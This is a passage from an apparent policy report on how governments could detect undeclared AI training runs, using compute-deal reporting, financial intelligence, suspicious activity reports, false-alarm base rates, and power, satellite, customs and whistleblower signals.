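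The p-percent rule also assumes that a rival knows only its own figure. Large listed companies publish their capital spending, so outsiders can subtract several figures from a total. If the four biggest buyers spend $740 billion in 2026 and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft meet their targets, about $150 billion is left for Meta. Meta publishes its own spending, so this reveals nothing secret. If the fourth company were an unlisted lab, outsiders could estimate its spending the same way, even if it had published nothing.

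Nvidia's customers can do something similar with its accounts. The direct customer that provided 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 presumably recognises itself. It can then work out that two others each bought about $12.7 billion of equipment and, if it knows the industry well, guess who they are.

### Totals, delays and confidential reports

A government could publish totals promptly, publish the details after a delay, or keep the reports confidential. It could also combine these, and the right mix depends on who needs the information.

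The public and Congress can see how fast computing power is growing from totals alone. Where an exact total would reveal too much, the agency can give a range. If it described the spending in the example state as between $25 billion and $50 billion, B would learn only that the others had spent between $16 billion and $41 billion. But readers would not notice if spending in the state rose by half, from $30 billion to $45 billion.

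Delayed publication has worked for a more sensitive subject, banks' borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed has had to name every bank that borrows from its emergency lending facility, the discount window, about two years after the loan. Investors can't start a run on a bank because of a loan it took two years ago, but historians and Congress can still check who received help.

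A two-year delay in publication would leave figures on computing power badly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so the 2023 figure, published two years later, would have been about one-seventeenth of the current one. Publishing data that old would do the company little harm and would be useless as a warning, but outsiders could still use it to check whether a threshold had been in the right place and whether companies had reported truthfully. At the same growth rate, a figure published after six months would be roughly half the current one, and that delay might still be long enough to protect a company's plans.

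Only confidential reporting gives a regulator names, amounts and dates soon enough to act on them. Companies would have some legal protection because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read this exemption broadly, to cover information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

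Secrecy makes it harder to hold the regulator to account. If an agency received 14 reports and ignored a warning in one of them, nobody outside the agency would know. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing how many companies had to report, how many filed late and how many discrepancies it investigated. These figures wouldn't reveal any company's spending, though breaking them down too finely could identify a late filer.

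The government could receive full reports each quarter, publish national totals soon afterwards and release the details once they had lost most of their commercial value. Companies that already publish their spending would lose little, so the confidentiality would mainly benefit unlisted labs and smaller cloud companies.

### Whether a regulator would act against the largest firms

A regulator may hesitate to punish a company on which much of the economy depends. Barr warned that a large fall in the value of AI investments could reduce output, because companies would invest less and people who had lost money would spend less. The four largest data-centre companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua. An official about to announce an investigation of one of them would know that markets might react badly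 and that politicians might blame the agency.

The best-documented case of such hesitation comes from banking. In 2012, HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering at least $881 million through its accounts. It paid $1.9 billion but avoided a criminal conviction. The following year Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge could harm the economy. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee found that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC, partly because they were concerned about the effect on the financial system.

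But the government has punished large firms since then. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and paid $8.9 billion, and TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money. BIS has also punished a firm in a concentrated industry, fining Seagate, one of only three large makers of hard drives, $300 million in 2023 for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The fine was BIS's largest of that kind so far, though Seagate could pay it over five years.

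In AI, the government has a more direct conflict of interest. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. BIS decides whether to allow these sales, so a refusal would now cost the government money. This is a reason to worry about BIS's independence, but it doesn't prove that BIS has ignored a violation.

No general duty to report compute deals has yet been tested against a dominant firm. BIS never finalised its 2024 reporting rule, and the first monthly reports under its November 2026 export rule were due only on 1 December. Bank supervisors have at least been willing to examine the subject, though studying large firms and warning about them is politically much easier than fining them. In May 2026 the New York Fed (2026) asked its financial advisers "Where is the leverage actually sitting?" and how to assess the risks of concentrated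 AI financing. The Fed published its own analysis six months later.

Dependence on a few firms should weaken a reporting duty less than it weakens a licence requirement. Enforcing a licence may require BIS to stop a company from installing chips that cost billions of dollars, which would also affect its suppliers, lenders and customers. To enforce a reporting duty, BIS only has to make the company submit a form, and the data centre can keep running. The fine has to be large enough to matter, unlike the $10,000 maximum for the rule BIS proposed in 2024. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $12 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion. A smaller fine that grew automatically with each day of delay might work better, because no official would have to decide whether to confront one of the country's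 largest companies.

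## From a reported transaction to a suspected training run

Suppose a government learns that a newly formed company has ordered $1.6 billion of servers. As in the earlier example, that buys 32,000 H100s, enough to do 10^26 operations in 90 days. An analyst has to find out who will use the chips and where they will go, and whether both match what the user has declared. The government can then decide whether to investigate.

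### Following one report

If the buyer is a leasing vehicle like AI XPV Platform, the analyst should ask for the lease, which names the company with the right to use the chips. If nobody has signed a lease yet, the seller's KYC records may at least show who owns or controls the buyer.

An analyst can easily convert the money into computing power if the report gives the chip model and quantity. If it gives only a price, the estimate could be far off. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska cost $9.0 billion and holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, or about $45,000 each. For late 2028 it projects a total cost of $15.0 billion and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or less than $17,000 each. $1.6 billion would buy about 35,000 H100-equivalents at the first price and about 96,000 at the second. Other buyers might pay more than Google, which uses its own TPUs.

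The delivery address could be a warehouse, so the analyst also has to find the data centre. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 32,000 H100s need about 45 megawatts, including cooling, so the analyst can look for building permits and grid connections of that size. Epoch AI often gets a site's precise address from a permit, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations.

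Chips are much easier to trace to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified sites housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with access to customs and electricity records should do better.

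Finally, the analyst compares the cluster's capacity with the work its user has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and a verifier checks it, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Our 32,000 chips supply about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified records cover 60 million of these, the remaining 9 million could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's limit but far below 10^26.

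Without such a register, an analyst has only the purchase, lease and delivery records. These can show who owns the chips, who may use them, how much computing they can do and roughly when they will be ready. They can't show whether the chips train a model or serve users, and Epoch AI notes that the same data centres may do both. Even the user's identity can be uncertain. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that rental arrangements for a site are sometimes secret.

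Financial accounts can hint at how a cluster is used. If a cluster costs $300 million a year and earned nothing from customers in its first year, its user is probably doing research or has failed to find customers. An analyst would need other evidence to tell which.

### Financial intelligence for AI agreements

Financial intelligence is the use of payment, loan and ownership records to detect hidden activity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it among ten ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI agreement. The paper suggests that governments require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and to monitor payments to known chip makers. Governments could then compare the financial data with customs records.

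Comparing reported payments with customs records would probably produce the clearest leads. If a company paid a server maker $160 million but customs recorded only $100 million of servers arriving, an analyst could ask what happened to the other $60 million. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as a later shipment or a maintenance contract. Payments to chip makers are harder to interpret because many come from server builders.

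A government can use financial intelligence without the suspected country's consent, which inspections require. However, the government sees only payments that pass through banks it can order to report them. An American agency might learn of a foreign lab's dollar payment to a server dealer, but not of a ministry's payment in local currency to a chip maker in its own country.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that buyers could hide behind shell companies, and that customs data can miss locally made or older chips. Their precedent for financial intelligence is a bank's report in the early 2010s that led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The comparison is only partly convincing, because bribes tend to involve payments with no obvious business purpose, whereas a company buying servers for a secret project makes the same payments as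 any other server buyer.

Financial intelligence has also received little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements and found that only two, by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, included it. Seven included a registry of chip locations.

### Reporting on suspicion

Wasil and colleagues' bribery case began with a suspicious activity report. American banks must file one when a transaction looks wrong to them, whereas the cash reports described earlier depend only on the amount. The duty to report suspicious activity generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Banks are not allowed to tell the customer about a suspicious activity report.

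A reporting trigger based on suspicion depends less on the transaction amount than one based on size alone. According to GAO, if the Treasury had doubled the thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports in 2018 but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. A suspicion-based trigger for compute transactions would need adjusting less often as chip prices fell.

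A bank might report a month-old company with no staff that pays $80 million to a server dealer. Since 2023, American banks have been able to mark such reports with a special term for suspected evasion of export controls. But a legitimate SPV looks much like such a company. AI XPV Platform was new and presumably had no staff, so a bank would have recognised it as ordinary mainly by the well-known firms behind it.

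Evidence on how often investigators use these reports is mixed. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of cash reports between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). GAO calculated that the $10,000 threshold, set in 1972, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. Adjusting it would have cut the number of cash reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90%.

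Banks and other businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal. O'Donoghue says FBI investigations that year involved about 22,000 reports, equal to less than 0.5% of the number filed. The comparison is rough, since other agencies also use the reports and an investigation may draw on ones from earlier years. Sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most of the reports.

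The reports look more useful if one starts from the investigations. About 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 were directly linked to suspicious activity or cash reports, according to RegReport (2024). At the Internal Revenue Service, nearly 80% of criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in suspicious activity reports, but only 11.7% began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing (CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). Investigators apparently use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. A similar archive of compute deals would help a government reconstruct a hidden project's purchases, but would help less in discovering the project before training began.

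A compute agency would at least have less to read. If it received 2,000 reports a year, about eight per working day, its staff could read them all. It should also record how each inquiry ends so that it can learn how often its alarms are false. American authorities still lack such records for financial crime, and GAO has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations.

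### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 2 of the 2,000 reported deals belong to undeclared training projects, and the agency has a test that flags 90% of such deals and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the 2 deals and about 100 of the other 1,998. A flagged deal therefore has less than a 2% chance of belonging to an undeclared project, even though the test is right about 95% of the time. False alarms far outnumber correct flags because only 1 in 1,000 reported deals belongs to an undeclared project.

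A second test can greatly improve the odds if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that both tests have the same error rates.

| Rule for flagging a deal | Undeclared deals flagged, of 2 | Innocent deals flagged | Chance that a flagged deal is undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Both tests, with independent errors | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| Both tests, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
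| Either test, with independent errors | 2.0 | 195 | 1% |

Requiring both tests to be positive cuts the false alarms from 100 to 5, but the agency misses 19% of undeclared projects instead of 10%. The improvement mostly disappears if both tests raise false alarms at the same facilities. A cryptocurrency mine, for instance, has high electricity use and a lot of cooling equipment, so it could trigger alarms based on both power use and satellite images. A record of chip purchases would be a better second signal here, because a cryptocurrency mine has no reason to buy AI chips.

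The agency can accept a high share of false alarms if the next step takes little work. At ten hours each, checking 102 flagged deals takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Most checks could end with a letter asking the company who will use the chips. Sending inspectors to 100 innocent companies would be much harder to justify, so the agency should look for a second signal before inspecting.

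These error rates are invented. No government has run such a system for compute deals long enough to measure the real ones.

### Power measurements

Power use is an obvious second signal, but until recently its error rate was unknown too. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that "no published study quantifies false positive rates for power-based training detection". Researchers have since published some false positive rates, but none from a large working data centre.

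Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a rhythm in a whole site's electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, and power use falls during each exchange. The method follows this rhythm even if its speed changes, and it needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

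In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording. An innocent site produces 288 recordings a day, so it would cause about three false alarms daily. When the method combined a full day's recordings into one decision, it raised false alarms on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days and still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

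These are impressive results for such a simple meter, but real sites may behave differently from the simulation. Work other than training can also produce the rhythm the meter detects, so a company that processes a large batch of user requests overnight might trigger an alarm. Detecting a run also does not show how large it is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computing.

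Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single physical chip and compared the current with earlier recordings of the work its operator had declared. The sensor wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second samples when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. A monitor that waited for several suspicious samples before raising an alarm gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

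One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if the same rate applied separately to each of our 32,000 chips, the site would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, which a large training run should cause. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work.

Two other studies used labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 1,610 samples of current from a single GPU, and Kimpson gives its accuracy as 97%. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached 98.2% accuracy using the built-in sensors of nine types of GPU, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Even if 98.2% accuracy meant a false-alarm rate of only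 1.8%, checking 2,000 innocent sites once each would produce 36 false alarms.

### Satellites, customs records and insiders

The power methods work only once someone has installed a meter or sensor at a known site, so a government would normally use them after a transaction report. Some other signals appear earlier or can help locate an unknown site.

| Signal | When it appears | Known accuracy | Innocent explanations |
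|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | During construction, months or years before the site is complete | One classifier found all data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones | An ordinary data centre |
| Customs records | When chips cross a border | Unknown | Resale, spare stock or an ordinary cloud business |
| Electricity company's records | When the site starts drawing power | Unknown for AI sites | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters or chemical plants |
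| Whistleblowers | At any time, including during planning | Unknown | A misunderstanding or a grudge |
| Cloud company's workload records | While the chips run | 95% at identifying training when customers cooperate | Other heavy computing |
| Site power meter | During training | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms per five minutes, in simulations | Batch processing of user requests |
| Sensor on a single chip | During training | False alarms on 0.1% to 0.6% of five-second samples | Declared work missing from the recordings |

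The satellite result comes from one small analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, so the 45-megawatt site in our example should be visible by satellite unless its owner hid it. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like that of an ordinary commercial building.

Electricity records have a similar problem, because an analyst who searched them only for large, steady loads would find many cryptocurrency mining sites. Koopmanschap and Barten count 137 such sites in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

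Workload records are the most direct evidence of what rented chips are doing. Ansari points out that cloud companies already collect data on chip-hours, networking and power use for billing and fraud detection. The 95% figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to hide training.

Insiders can reveal a plan before anyone buys chips, and a government can pay them for the information. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, leading to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. Awards based on a percentage of penalties work only where the penalties are large. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 had a maximum fine of $10,000, so a 30% award would have been at most $3,000.

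*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that companies supplying other specialised data-centre components may have useful records. These records could help identify a buyer who got its chips from an unknown dealer but ordered the other equipment openly. News reports and social media posts may also reveal construction, which inspectors could then check.

"AML for AI", a 2026 proposal named after anti-money-laundering rules, would combine many such signals from public sources to look for hidden construction or training. The sources include company registers, import records, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and satellite images. Public tenders could be especially useful for finding state-backed buyers that publish no accounts. The proposal has no test results, and its author calls it very raw and took the suggested data sources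 from a chatbot.

Such a system would need a careful rule for combining its sources. If it used ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flagged any company that failed at least one, it would flag about 40% of innocent companies, or about 800 out of 2,000.

### Secrecy and surveillance

A record of a lab's chip orders could help a competitor guess when its next model will be ready, so a leak of compute reports could harm companies that had done nothing wrong. A promise of confidentiality doesn't guarantee that the reports will stay secret. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations published an investigation based partly on many leaked suspicious activity reports, which are supposed to be confidential.

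Suspicion also burdens innocent companies. In the example with one test, about 100 of them come under suspicion each year. If banks file the reports in secret, as they do for money laundering, those companies can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Asking the company early would usually be fairer, though it would warn anyone who was hiding a project. An agency could reasonably ask the company first when a deal only looks unusual, and check other records first when it has specific evidence of deception.

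Several proposals would limit what investigators see. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart discuss "zero-knowledge" checks, which would confirm that a chip is doing its declared work without revealing anything else. Most of the methods they cover still need years of development.

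Rahman and Tajdari say their method preserves privacy because it doesn't read a model's weights, training data or settings. That is an advantage over inspecting code, but physical measurements can reveal more than their users intend. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A rule for such sensors should therefore limit how finely they measure and who may see the raw readings.

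Limits on sharing bank data would also require an agency to justify some of its requests. This would slow an investigation but make it harder to search the records of companies that nobody has reason to suspect.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Deleting a report once the agency has cleared a company protects that company from later leaks and misuse. But the tax investigators' figures suggest that old reports are most useful when someone becomes a suspect for another reason. The agency could keep the basic facts of each deal, such as the buyer, chips and date, for several years but delete its notes about why the deal had looked suspicious. If the buyer later appeared in a customs discrepancy or a whistleblower's account, the agency could still reconstruct the buyer's purchases.
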